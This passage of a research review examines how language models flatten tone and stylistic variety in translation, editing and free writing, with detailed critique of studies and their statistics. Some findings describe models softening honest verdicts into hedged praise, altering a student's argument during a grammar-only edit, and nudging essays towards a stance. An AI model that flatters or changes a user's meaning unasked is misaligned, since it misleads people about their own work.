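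The estimate is uncertain because real scorers are never perfectly calibrated, and one that used the full range of human ratings could have the same typical error. For Japanese, though, such a scorer would need a correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, and it could then cut its error from 0.160 to about 0.147 by moving all its predictions closer to the average. Training on squared error rewards this adjustment, so substantial shrinkage is more likely.

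On the other hand, some of the loss that remains after the correction could still be due to the scorers, which were trained on native text and may handle translations worse. A phrase that no native speaker would write might get a middling score because the scorer fails to detect its tone. The human ratings are also averages from three people who often disagreed, so part of their spread is noise that no scorer could predict from the text.

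The source comments don't explain the gap, since the English ratings have a standard deviation of 0.22, about the same as the others. An easy, direct check would be to run each scorer on native comments that it didn't see in training and compare the results with its scores for translations. It would be better still to have native speakers rate a mixture of native and translated comments without knowing which was which.

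Until someone does this, the figures support a moderate loss of politeness spread in GPT-4's translations rather than a halving. The paper gives no comparable standard deviations for intimacy or formality, so the figures provide little evidence about either. The alignment scores are separate evidence that doesn't depend on the scorers having the same range as human raters.

### RASTA: choosing examples by style

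RASTA (Retrieval-Augmented STylistic Alignment) shows the model how native speakers of the target language write at the same level of politeness, intimacy or formality as the source. Many earlier methods for controlling style in translation imposed a chosen style, for instance by adding a "formal" tag to the input, whereas RASTA tries to match the source's own style.

It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. For English comments going into Japanese, it works as follows:

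1. Sort native English and native Japanese comments by politeness level. Embed them and average the embeddings at each level to get a centroid, the central point of each group.
2. Have the model translate the English comments into Japanese with a plain prompt, then calculate centroids for these translations too.
3. For each level, calculate the step from the English centroid to the native Japanese one, and the step from the English centroid to the translated Japanese one. The difference between the two steps is the alignment vector.
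4. Embed the new English comment and add the alignment vector for its politeness level.
5. Find the five native Japanese comments in the training data whose embeddings point in the direction most similar to that of the result.
6. Put those five comments in the translation prompt, together with the source's politeness score and an instruction to match it.

The English centroid cancels out in step 3. If N is the native Japanese centroid, T the translated one and E the English one, the alignment vector is (N − E) − (T − E) = N − T, which is the average difference between native and machine-translated Japanese at one level of politeness.

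Havaldar and colleagues found that this difference was large. The centroids of translated and native politeness texts were 2.3 to 2.7 units apart, even at the same level of politeness. Within one language, polite and rude texts were only 2.0 apart, and random groups of the same size were 0.5 apart. But people writing in different languages may discuss different things, even when writing about the same articles, so some of the distance may not be stylistic.

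The researchers compared RASTA with the plain prompt and with a longer prompt that asked GPT-4 to preserve the style and warned against translating word for word. The average alignment scores were:

| Style | Plain prompt | "Preserve style" prompt | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Intimacy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Formality | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

For intimacy, just asking for the right style produced most of the gain, and in Spanish RASTA (0.59) did worse than the plain prompt (0.62). For politeness and formality, the examples and scores added much more. Politeness improved most from English into Japanese, where alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.71. Both results used the same Japanese scorer, so a bad scorer can't be the only reason the original result was low.

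RASTA also raised the standard deviations of politeness from 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.18, 0.13 and 0.15, an average increase of 36%. This comparison is much fairer than the one with native ratings because the same scorers judged both sets of translations. It shows that GPT-4 could produce a wider range of politeness than it did by default.

It is harder to tell whether RASTA overcorrects. Its translations are less varied than the human ratings but slightly more varied than the estimated scorer output for native text, so it may exaggerate some differences. The researchers noticed overcorrected style while developing the prompt and revised the prompt to reduce it. In the example of the rude Japanese comment, RASTA's English restores the irritation with "It is rather inconvenient" and "not my personal fixation", but it also adds "it's important to note", which has no counterpart in the Japanese.

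The experiment doesn't show which part of RASTA produces the gain. The "preserve style" prompt lacks both the source's style score and the five examples, so the score alone might account for some of it. The examples also come from the data used to train the scorers. If GPT-4 picks up phrases that a scorer learned to respond to, its alignment score could overstate the improvement a reader would notice.

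In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues found that language models still have difficulty with literary translation when only a set of examples conveys the desired style. This makes it more plausible that RASTA's explicit score helps. Testing RASTA with randomly chosen examples, and with no examples but the same score, would settle whether it does.

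### The cost on a smaller model

On GPT-4, RASTA barely changed the standard quality scores. On Llama 3.2 11B, it raised average alignment from 0.52 to 0.63 for politeness, from 0.48 to 0.52 for intimacy and from 0.44 to 0.64 for formality. But translation quality, as scored by GEMBA, fell from 90 to 85 for politeness, from 86 to 63 for intimacy and from 93 to 73 for formality.

Havaldar and colleagues found that Llama often copied information from the examples into its translations. When translating a complaint about one article, for instance, it might add a detail from someone else's complaint about another. For most purposes, such an error is worse than a bland tone. The researchers developed the prompt for GPT-4 and suggest that one written for Llama might avoid the problem.

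Asking Llama to preserve style didn't work well either. Alignment hardly changed for politeness, and it fell from 0.48 to 0.45 for intimacy and from 0.44 to 0.38 for formality. The same instruction worked much better with GPT-4, so its usefulness depends on the model.

### What bilingual readers preferred

To check the results without relying on scorers, the researchers recruited three bilingual people for each of six language pairs. All were fluent in English and native speakers of the other language. They saw 30 texts, each with a translation by RASTA and one from the "preserve style" prompt, and chose the translation that better preserved the style. The researchers left out intimacy because much of the intimacy collection is sexually explicit.

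The majority preferred RASTA for 61% of the politeness texts and 63% of the formality texts. With 90 texts per style, these results would be fairly unlikely if readers had no preference (p is about 0.045 and 0.015 in a simple binomial test). The results for single languages range from 60% to 67% of 30 texts, and any one of them could easily be due to chance.

Readers agreed only weakly with one another, with average correlations of 0.17 for politeness and 0.25 for formality. This is partly because tone is subjective, and perhaps also because many pairs of translations were nearly the same. In the published sample question, the two Spanish versions differ mainly in a few function words and the placement of one adjective.

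The study may also have favoured RASTA. Before starting, participants read that some translations would add or change information to better reflect the original's politeness, and they had to mark a similar statement as true to pass an attention check. This may have made them more forgiving of additions. On the other hand, the study compared RASTA with the better of the two ordinary prompts, so the preference for RASTA might have been larger against GPT-4's default translations.

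### Newer translation systems

GPT-4 and the other models in this experiment are now several generations old. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) tested ten newer and older systems on dialogue from film and television subtitles, translating in every direction between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. The systems included Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Google Translate.

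Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no requirements for each of 5,624 lines, then judged that line's translations against it. The requirements covered meaning, then intent and tone, then social fit, such as the right register and forms of respect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the systems tested, but comparisons with other judges showed no sign that it favoured its own translations.

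Gemini's translations met about 90% of the requirements overall, but all ten systems did best on meaning, worse on intent and tone, and worst on social fit. For example, one Indonesian line tells someone that nobody can change the past. Google Translate's Korean version scored a high 0.895 on COMETKiwi but met only 2 of 23 requirements, because it sounded too cold for a remark that should have been warm.

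The standard metrics could identify badly garbled translations, but their correlation with the checklist results collapsed once the translations were fluent. Of the Gemini translations that each metric ranked in its top quarter, 10% to 12% met at most 60% of their requirements. The blind spot that Havaldar and colleagues found therefore persists with newer models and other languages.

The decline from meaning to social fit is harder to interpret as a measure of lost tone. The requirements in the three groups may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to translation, and the judge was also less reliable on social fit. When Haznitrama and Oh had native speakers check a sample of its verdicts, the speakers agreed with the judge 75% of the time. The researchers estimate that it was up to 19 percentage points too harsh in three of the four languages. Google Translate and the other dedicated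 translation systems also received only the text, while the chat models received information about who was speaking and why.

The test can't show whether models neutralise the rudest language, because a safety filter removed lines with profanity, insults and slurs. It also doesn't measure how much tone varies across translations. A translation can fail on tone by being too cold, too familiar or too rude, and the overall score doesn't distinguish between these failures.

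*The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) examines another feature of casual language, the hesitations, repetitions and false starts of ordinary speech. Nearly all the speech translation systems tested, in eight languages, scored higher for preserving meaning than for preserving style. The gap was largest for Canary, which tended to turn halting speech into fluent text. Scores for meaning and style aren't necessarily comparable, but the type of error is familiar, since the translation makes the speaker sound more composed.

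Better instructions help newer models too. Haznitrama and Oh gave seven models a set of difficult lines with four kinds of instructions. When simply asked to translate, the models met 36.4% of the checklist requirements. Describing the situation raised this to 40.3%, asking the model to consider the purpose and tone raised it to 49.0%, and adding notes on the two cultures raised it to 51.3%. The final gain may be slightly inflated, because the program that wrote the checklists was also given the cultural notes.

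Part of the loss is a default that users can change, although they need to know what tone they want. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) treats tone as a choice that translation guidelines should make explicit for online posts, which are full of slang, typos and unconventional punctuation. A company translating customer complaints for a database may want tidy sentences, while a moderator deciding whether a post is a threat needs to know how angry it sounded. If the instructions don't specify the style, a test that penalises every smoothed-out typo will count some reasonable translations as failures.

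## What is lost when a model edits a person's text?

Unlike a translator, who has to replace every word, an editor can leave most of them unchanged. When a model changes a text's tone while editing it, differences between languages can't explain the change.

Van Nuenen gives an example from a school leaver's post about a breakup, which GPT-5.4 rewrote when asked to improve it. The writer opens by explaining that the couple had been friends for years before they started dating.

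| Original | GPT-5.4 | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "We'd been friends" | "We had been friends" | A contraction |
| "year 9" | "Year 9" | Casual lower case |
| "and stayed friends" | ", and we stayed close" | The repetition of "friends", and the run-on join between clauses |
| "up until last year" | "until last year" | A chatty extra word |
| "when we decided to date, the year we finished school" | The same two clauses in the opposite order | The sense of an afterthought |

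In this sentence, the number of commas rises from one to three and the number of first-person pronouns from three to four, although these pronouns usually become rarer in van Nuenen's rewrites. Later in the post, "I can't stop crying" becomes "I cannot stop crying". Van Nuenen thinks the original's breathless syntax conveys how overwhelmed the writer is, and that the rewrite sounds composed. That is plausible, but he didn't test it on readers.

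### Thirteen markers in 300 stories

The stories average 244 words. Each of the three models rewrote every story under three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt was to improve the story while keeping its meaning. The second added an instruction to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone", and the third was simply to rewrite the story. The table shows the average change across the models for the first prompt.

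| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | +53% |
| Richness in words used only once (Honoré's R) | +33% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Share of the text made up of the 50 commonest words | −11.5% |
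| Repetition of words (Yule's K) | −20% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The figure for dashes looks enormous because only 26% of the original stories had any. That share rose to 72% after editing.

All 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models. Some of this agreement is expected, because several of the markers measure repetition in different ways. The models differed a lot in how much they changed the text, with an average effect size, ignoring direction, of 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

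The rise in emotion words doesn't necessarily mean the stories became more emotional. If function words make up about half of a story, cutting their share by 8% raises the share of all other words by about 8%. This could account for more than half of the 14% rise.

The average change in contractions also obscures differences between kinds of text. GPT-5.4 cut contractions in transcribed speech but slightly increased them in Reddit posts and written recollections.

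A more varied vocabulary didn't make the stories less conventional. Van Nuenen measured how well GPT-2, a much older model, could predict each text. All three models' rewrites were more predictable than the originals. GPT-5.4's rewrites were the most predictable, even though GPT-5.4 changed the 13 markers least.

The rewrites also contained fewer words like "because", more abstract nouns, and more hindsight phrases such as "looking back". The narrator of a rewritten story tends to sound like someone who has already made sense of what happened.

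### Does it help to ask for the author's voice?

Dropping the word "improve" from the prompt made little difference. The average effect size was 1.11 with the improvement prompt and 1.16 when the models were just told to rewrite. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced it to 0.76, which is 32% lower than with the improvement prompt.

The instruction roughly halved the changes in emotion words and word length but reduced the changes in first-person pronouns and function words by only about 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users can stop a model from adding things more easily than they can stop it from removing them. His result for contractions doesn't fit this explanation, because the average loss of contractions almost disappeared under the same prompt. But part of that improvement came from GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrecting by adding contractions.

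Asking Claude to preserve the author's voice brought its rewrites closer to the originals on average, but it also made them more like one another. When asked only to improve the stories, Claude reduced the variation between them on 45 of 58 features, with a median fall in variance of 26%. When asked to preserve the author's voice, it reduced variation on 55 features, and the median fall was 34%. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the choice of prompt made little difference to how similar the stories became.

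Claude could impose the same idea of a personal voice on many different authors. One writer described messaging a stranger whose username suggested they were unhappy. When asked to preserve the writer's voice, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and "Even strangers. Maybe especially strangers." These additions are intimate, but nothing in the original sounds like them. A study that measured only average intimacy might count the edit as a success.

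### Would a person make the same edits?

Van Nuenen had no human edits of the same stories, so he couldn't tell how much of the change is normal in editing. Abdulhai and colleagues were able to compare models' edits with people's. They used drafts that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, about whether self-driving cars are a good idea. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

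The students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The models also replaced much more of the vocabulary than the students did. This was measured with a score that is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude's averaged 0.476 and many of GPT-5 mini's were above 0.7.

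Much of the model editing is therefore more drastic than these students' own revisions from the same advice. But the students may not have wanted to spend long on revising, and a professional editor might have changed more. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well models preserve a writer's choices than of how well they edit.

Abdulhai and colleagues also conclude that models change a text heavily even when asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections, but their prompts make this less convincing. They describe the minimal edits as only necessary corrections, yet the prompt they list is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which restricts only the length. With this prompt, Claude changed the vocabulary even more than it did in a general revision.

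The grammar prompt asked only for grammar corrections, but in the main experiment the model also received the expert's comments, which could concern claims, evidence and reasoning. Without those comments, the essays barely changed on the researchers' measure of meaning. On one version of the measure, the average shift was 0.012 for Gemini and 0.013 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.033 and 0.042 with the comments. Advice to strengthen the argument conflicts with a request to correct only grammar, and a user who wants a light edit can avoid that conflict by leaving out such feedback and asking only for grammar corrections.

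### How much variety disappears?

Sourati and colleagues studied trends in published writing and also tested how rewriting by a model affects how much texts vary (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). They used older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) and scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures. Four concern vocabulary, such as how often words repeat, and the fifth is the typical distance between grammatically linked words.

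They report that rewriting reduced the variance of this score by 21% to 50% where the change was significant, but their table of results also contains a significant reduction of 18%, for Gemini correcting the grammar of research abstracts. In the exception described earlier, Llama 3 raised the variance for the abstracts by 23%. The prompt called for the best syntax and grammar plus "other revisions that are necessary", which allowed changes beyond correcting mistakes.

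The loss occurred with many different prompts. The researchers tried ten more with GPT-3.5, including requests for clarity, plain language and a more natural sound. On Reddit stories, all 12 prompts reduced the variance, by 18% to 45%. On abstracts, 11 of the 12 reduced it, and the request for better fluency left it unchanged.

The drop in variance depends on the kind of text. Variance fell by 23% to 64% in speeches from the US Congress, depending on the model and prompt. But in students' stream-of-consciousness essays, it barely changed when GPT-3.5 rephrased them (0.0151 to 0.0152) and rose slightly when Llama 3 did (0.0150 to 0.0159). The researchers overstate the pattern when they describe it as general across their collections.

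Text length could explain some of the reductions. Words repeat more as a text gets longer, so long and short texts get different vocabulary scores even if one person wrote them in the same style. If a model shortens long stories more than short ones, their complexity scores will become more alike partly because the stories are closer in length. Comparing extracts of equal length would show how much of the reduction remains.

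The complexity score also doesn't measure politeness, intimacy or formality. Counts of particular kinds of words come closer to measuring tone, and Sourati and colleagues compared these before and after GPT-3.5 rephrased texts. In Facebook posts, the average score for swearing fell from 0.247 to 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its variance fell from 0.0493 to 0.0002. The variance of conversational words such as "yeah" and "um" fell by 85%. When a model removes nearly all the swearing, it also removes nearly all the difference between people who swear a lot and people who swear a little.

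Emotion words didn't always follow this pattern. In the congressional speeches, words for positive emotions and words for sadness both became more common. The variance more than doubled for the positive words and nearly doubled for the sadness words. A model can evidently flatten a text's casual language without flattening its emotional vocabulary.

### Can a classifier still identify the writer?

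Language carries hints about the person who wrote it. Sourati and colleagues tested whether these hints survive rewriting, using four collections of texts with known facts about the writers. Students had written essays and taken a personality test, Facebook users had answered a questionnaire about moral values, and 57 online workers had reacted to news articles and completed an empathy questionnaire. The fourth collection contained speeches by 710 members of Congress whose age, gender and party were known.

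The researchers trained several kinds of classifier to predict these traits from the original texts, then ran them on the rewritten versions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a group and is usually right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1. The last column below shows each fall in F1 as a share of the classifier's original advantage over guessing.

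| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Guessing | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

These classifiers weren't much better than guessing before the rewriting, so an average fall of about six points is substantial. For age, rewriting removed most of their advantage over guessing.

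On rewritten text, their mistakes also leaned towards labelling authors as older, male and Democratic. All three labels come from the congressional speeches, some of which date from the nineteenth century. "Older" here means sounding more like the older members of Congress, so the result doesn't show that a model makes a teenager's email sound like an older person's.

The classifiers were trained only on original texts, so they may have failed on rewritten ones because the style was unfamiliar, even if the models erased no information about the writers. Suppose younger speakers use four contractions per hundred words and older speakers use two, and a classifier learns to draw the line at three. If a model removes two contractions per hundred words from everyone, the younger speakers have two left and the older speakers none. The classifier now labels everyone as older, although the difference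 between the groups is as large as before. A new classifier trained on the rewritten texts would draw the line at one and label everyone correctly.

This is a shift without loss of spread. It would produce both observed results, a lower score and a lean towards one label.

For care, the moral value concerned with compassion and avoiding harm, the classifiers had a higher F1 score on rewritten texts (0.648) than on originals (0.619). The models had no information about the authors except the text, so rewriting couldn't have added any. The F1 score must therefore depend on how well a text suits the classifier as well as on how much it reveals about its author.

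The researchers also kept only classifiers that had beaten chance on the original texts. Some of these will have done so partly by luck, and a lucky score tends to fall when the test changes. Some of the luck may carry over because the rewritten texts are versions of the originals, but this selection probably exaggerates the loss a little.

Researchers could check this by training classifiers on rewritten texts and testing them on other rewritten texts. If the scores recovered, the information would still be there in a different form. Whatever its cause, the drop in scores matters to a hospital or an employer that already uses a classifier trained on ordinary writing. It is less relevant to the claim that models erase people's identities.

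### Which word cues survive?

Sourati and colleagues also measured how strongly particular kinds of words correlate with particular traits. This is better evidence of lost information, because a correlation doesn't change if a model removes the same number of words from everyone.

Some of the links became clearly weaker. Women used more negative emotion words than men in the original speeches, by 0.25 standard deviations, but the difference fell to 0.09 after rewriting. The correlation between age and the use of words about the future shrank from −0.09 to −0.037. The link between long words and openness to experience mostly disappeared, perhaps because the models used longer words in everyone's text.

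Other links barely changed. The correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words was 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after it, and the correlation between religious words and the moral value of purity went from 0.206 to 0.211. Women's texts still used more social words than men's. These cues mostly reflect what people discuss, which a model should keep when asked to rephrase a text.

The researchers call a cue lost when its correlation is no longer statistically significant, which makes some losses look bigger than they are. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell only slightly, from 0.064 to 0.055, as did the one between loyalty and words about friends, from 0.075 to 0.060. Both count as lost, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's press release, mentions both as examples of weakened patterns.

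The loyalty result may also contain an error. With more than 3,600 texts, a correlation of 0.060 would normally have a p-value of about 0.0003 before any correction for multiple tests, but the published value is 0.080. The range of uncertainty is also identical to the one for extraversion, which suggests that someone copied the figures.

This evidence suggests that rewriting removes some clues about the author and leaves others almost unchanged. The six-point fall probably comes partly from this loss and partly from the classifiers' unfamiliarity with the new style, but how much each contributes is unknown.

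### When the opinion changes too

Sourati and colleagues argue that the content of the texts survived when models changed their style. They turned each text into an embedding and found that 87% of rewrites had a similarity above 0.95 to their originals, where 1 is the maximum. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts and judged nearly all of them very similar in meaning. Van Nuenen used a different embedding model and found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories.

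High similarity shows that a rewrite is about the same thing, but the rewrite may still make a different claim. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example from Claude's grammar edits. A student had argued that America isn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the argument no longer makes sense. Nearly all the important words are the same, so the embeddings of the two versions might differ little.

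In the user study described earlier, the change was in the position people took. Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among people who relied heavily on a model. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people took no side without a model, about 51 in 100 would take no side when relying heavily on one.

The researchers randomly decided who had access to the model, GPT-4o mini, but not who relied on it. Of the 55 people with access, the researchers classed 28 as light users, who had the model write none of the text or less than 40% of it. That leaves 27 heavy users to compare with the 45 people who had no access. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let the model write for them. Comparing all 55 with all 45 would avoid this problem, though it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

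Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access to a model did, though both groups were about equally satisfied. Light users' ratings resembled those of people without access, which fits the idea that writers lose less creativity and voice when they ask a model for ideas or feedback than when they have it write the text. But heavy and light users were different people, so their ratings may differ for reasons other than how they used the model.

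A neutral stance is different from a neutral style, and models don't always push opinions towards the middle. Abdulhai and colleagues report that edits to the students' essays tended to move them towards supporting self-driving cars. They base this partly on a reading of examples, which is weaker evidence than a count of positions before and after editing. The finding is still a reason not to treat the user study as another measurement of neutralisation bias.

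Their analysis of peer reviews also concerns judgement more than style. Reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference, were not allowed to have AI write their reviews, but a detection program classed 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had one human review and one AI-generated review, so that both kinds covered the same research. They had GPT-4o pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review.

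About 14% of the human reviews criticised a paper's clarity, compared with 6% of the AI-generated ones. A conference that relied more on AI-generated reviews might therefore put less pressure on researchers to write clearly. The AI-generated reviews were more than twice as likely as the human ones to praise reproducibility, although few of either kind did so (about 4% and 2%).

The AI-generated reviews also gave slightly higher scores. The paper's abstract describes the difference as a full point, but the averages in the results are 4.43 and 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of 0.3. Averages don't show how widely the scores varied, so we can't tell from them whether very low and very high scores were also rarer in the AI-generated reviews.

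## Does text that models write themselves cover the human range?

Translators and editors work from a source text, which limits how far the style can drift. A model that writes its own text has no such limit, so researchers need to compare its writing with human writing that answers the same request. One way to do this is to cut a human text in two and have a model write the ending. The author's own ending then shows how the style should have continued.

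Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used this method in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. Their English texts came from BE21, a collection of recent British writing that includes news, scholarship, memoirs and romance, and their Czech texts came from Koditex, a similar collection. They gave each of 16 models the first 500 words of a text. The chat models were also told to continue "in the same manner and style". Base models needed no instruction because they continue text by default.

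### Six dimensions and one score

The researchers scored the English texts with the grammatical features that Biber listed in 1988. Many of these features rise and fall together, so Biber combined them into six dimensions. Dimension 1 runs from involved to informational writing. Frequent use of "you", the present tense and verbs like "believe" makes a text involved, while nouns and long words make it informational. Dimension 3 measures how much a text relies on its situation. "I left it over there yesterday" makes sense only to someone who knows what "it" is and where "there" is, whereas explicit writing would name the object and the place. Czech has its own eight dimensions, derived from 137 features.

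People's style also changes partway through a text. On average, the second parts of the English texts were 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. Milička and colleagues therefore compare the model's ending with the human ending, not with the opening, and they use the change between the two human parts as a yardstick:

score on a dimension = (average gap between human and model endings) ÷ (standard error of the average change between the two human parts)

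The standard error estimates how much that average change would vary if the researchers had picked other texts. If the change from first to second part has a standard deviation of 10 points across 400 texts, the standard error is 10/√400 = 0.5. A model whose endings are 5 points too informational then scores 5/0.5 = 10. To get a total for each model, the researchers square its scores on all the dimensions, add them up and take the square root.

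Standard errors shrink as samples grow, so a model that scores 10 here would score 20 with 1,600 texts. A score of 10 therefore doesn't mean the model drifted ten times as far as a human author. The scores can rank models on one collection, but they are a poor guide to how noticeable the drift would be to a reader.

The scores behind the headline ranking also measure only the average shift, so they can't detect neutralisation in the strict sense. If a model moved half the texts from +20 to +10 on a dimension and the other half from −20 to −10, the gaps would cancel out and the model would score a perfect 0, even though it had halved the spread. Milička and colleagues recognise that overly uniform text would also be a failure, and their plots of individual texts would show it.

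### Where the models drifted

In English, most models moved towards informational and explicit writing. The move towards explicit wording was the most consistent, and it was strong in many models. Nieth and colleagues similarly found that all their models overused clauses like "to whom I spoke" in conversation, and such clauses belong to the explicit end of Biber's dimension. Most models also became less abstract, on a dimension that depends largely on passive verbs, so they weren't simply writing more formally. They had little trouble matching how narrative a text was.

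The Czech scores were much worse. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a total of nearly 40, only slightly better than the worst totals in English. Some models missed the human style on all eight dimensions, which never happened in English, and others couldn't produce usable Czech.

The size of the gap between the languages is uncertain because the totals aren't on the same scale. A model that scored 10 on every dimension would have a total of 24.5 in English and 28.3 in Czech, just because Czech has two more dimensions. The standard errors also depend on how many texts each collection has and how consistent their authors' style is, and the Czech authors were more consistent. A fairer comparison would divide each gap by the standard deviation of human texts in that language. Still, the models that repeated one Czech sentence indefinitely or switched to English clearly had a problem, however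 the totals are scaled.

### Tuning, prompts and temperature

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style in English, with an average shift comparable to the difference between the two human parts. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did very well, especially on explicit wording, where most chat models failed. The chat version of Llama handled some texts well but erased the differences among others on Dimension 1, moving them to almost the same point deep in the informational end.

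Tuning may not explain all of this. The task suits base models, and the chat models received an extra instruction to write at least 5,000 words. Nieth and colleagues object more generally that a long human opening already contains the register's patterns, so the model only has to continue them. On this view, the method tests what a model learned in its original training, not whether it can work out the right register from a description of the situation. The objection seems right, but if chat models drift even after 500 words in the right style, they would probably drift at least as far without that opening.

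The system prompt made a large difference too. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a leaked copy of the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in November 2023, and compared it with their short instruction to continue the text. The long prompt shifted all genres by similar amounts and put the model near the bottom of the English ranking, with a style closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own under the short prompt. In Czech, the long prompt put it in the top quarter. The researchers also had to move the request to continue from the system prompt to the end of each text, so the wording of the ChatGPT prompt may not be the only cause.

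Temperature had no systematic effect. The same model usually had a similar profile at temperatures 0 and 1. One exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, where it continues text without a chat format. In English, it did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0. These profiles are averages and don't measure variety, which a low temperature would mainly be expected to reduce.

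The Czech National Corpus dates the English collection of model texts to July 2025, and the newest models in the study include GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Newer and larger models didn't reliably score better than older and smaller ones, so we can't tell whether later models have closed the gap.

### Less variety within a genre

Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) measured spread directly in *Domain Regeneration*. They had chat models from the Llama and Mistral families write new versions of Wikipedia articles and news stories from the title and opening words. The models also answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", given only the question. The researchers compared the human and model texts on reading level and four measures of sentence structure, such as how deeply phrases are nested.

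The large Llama models' writing had a narrower spread than human writing in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five measures in each of three genres. The exception was the depth of nesting in the Reddit answers. Human writing also usually had a long tail of unusually complex sentences, such as those with a clause as the subject ("That he left early surprised everyone"). On most measures, the models produced fewer of these complex sentences.

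The biggest reduction is probably misleading. Reading level, measured as a US school grade, had a standard deviation of 8.2 in the human news stories and only 2.1 in Llama 2's. But the researchers calculated reading level before cleaning the data, and the formula depends on sentence length. A page that lists 300 words without a full stop counts as one sentence and gets a grade above 100. If one story in 200 were like this and the others had a standard deviation of 3, the overall figure would be about 8. The human average is also higher than the median (12.6 compared with 11.8), as we would expect if a few extreme pages were raising it.

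For Wikipedia, the standard deviation fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which is more believable. Even here, length may explain part of the drop, because Llama's articles were nearly twice as long on average and scores for longer texts are less noisy. The measures of sentence structure show the same narrowing, and they are better evidence because the researchers took them sentence by sentence, after removing fragments and sentences of more than 500 words.

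The models' news and Wikipedia articles tended to be more complex than the human ones, while their Reddit answers were as complex or simpler, so the models didn't write all three genres in one middling style. Ju and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate the style of each genre. A simpler explanation for the Reddit answers is that the prompt called for an "Explain Like I'm Five style reply". A model that takes this literally will write more simply than the forum's users, who mostly write for older readers.

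The overshooting also didn't preserve every difference between genres. By median reading level, human news was 1.1 grades harder than human Wikipedia articles, but Llama 2's news was only 0.5 grades harder than its Wikipedia articles. These models seem to distinguish simple from complex genres but vary less than people do within each one. Nieth and colleagues also found that model text had less total variance than human writing in most registers, though not in conversation.

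### Giving feedback politely

Sentence structure is different from tone, so Zhao and Hawkins's study is a better guide to politeness. In their scenarios, someone who has written a poem or given a talk, for example, asks another person's opinion. The prompt includes the second person's true opinion, from 0 to 3 hearts, and their goal, which is to be informative, to be kind, or both. A fourth version leaves the goal unspecified.

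In the multiple-choice task described earlier, with options like "was bad" or "wasn't terrible", the larger models had learned much of the human pattern. GPT-4o's choices correlated with people's at 0.75, compared with 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.17 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. When the goal was to be both honest and kind about a poor performance, people and the best-fitting open model, Llama 3.3 70B, preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". When the only goal was to be informative, people often chose "was bad", but models sometimes still softened the verdict.

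When a model was given different characters to play, such as a teacher from Boston or a critic from Houston, it still gave the same verdict where people's choices varied. This is a loss of variety if the model is standing in for a population. But the model may be no more rigid than any one person, because the variation among humans comes from different people, each of whom might give the same verdict 30 times in a row.

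The researchers then removed the options and collected 624 free replies from 156 people and another 624 from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. People tended to use words like "awesome" and "great", while the models more often used "fabulous" and "excellent". For a poem that deserved two hearts, one person trying to be informative wrote "I think your poem has merit and it's pretty good", and a model wrote "I liked most of it but there's definitely room for improvement".

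The researchers labelled every compliment, hedge and other marker of politeness in the replies. Both people and models paid more compliments as the rating rose. But people also hedged less at higher ratings, while the models kept using hedges and other distancing phrases. Zhao and Hawkins call this a fundamental misalignment with human communication, and they worry that listeners will mistake hedged praise for faint praise.

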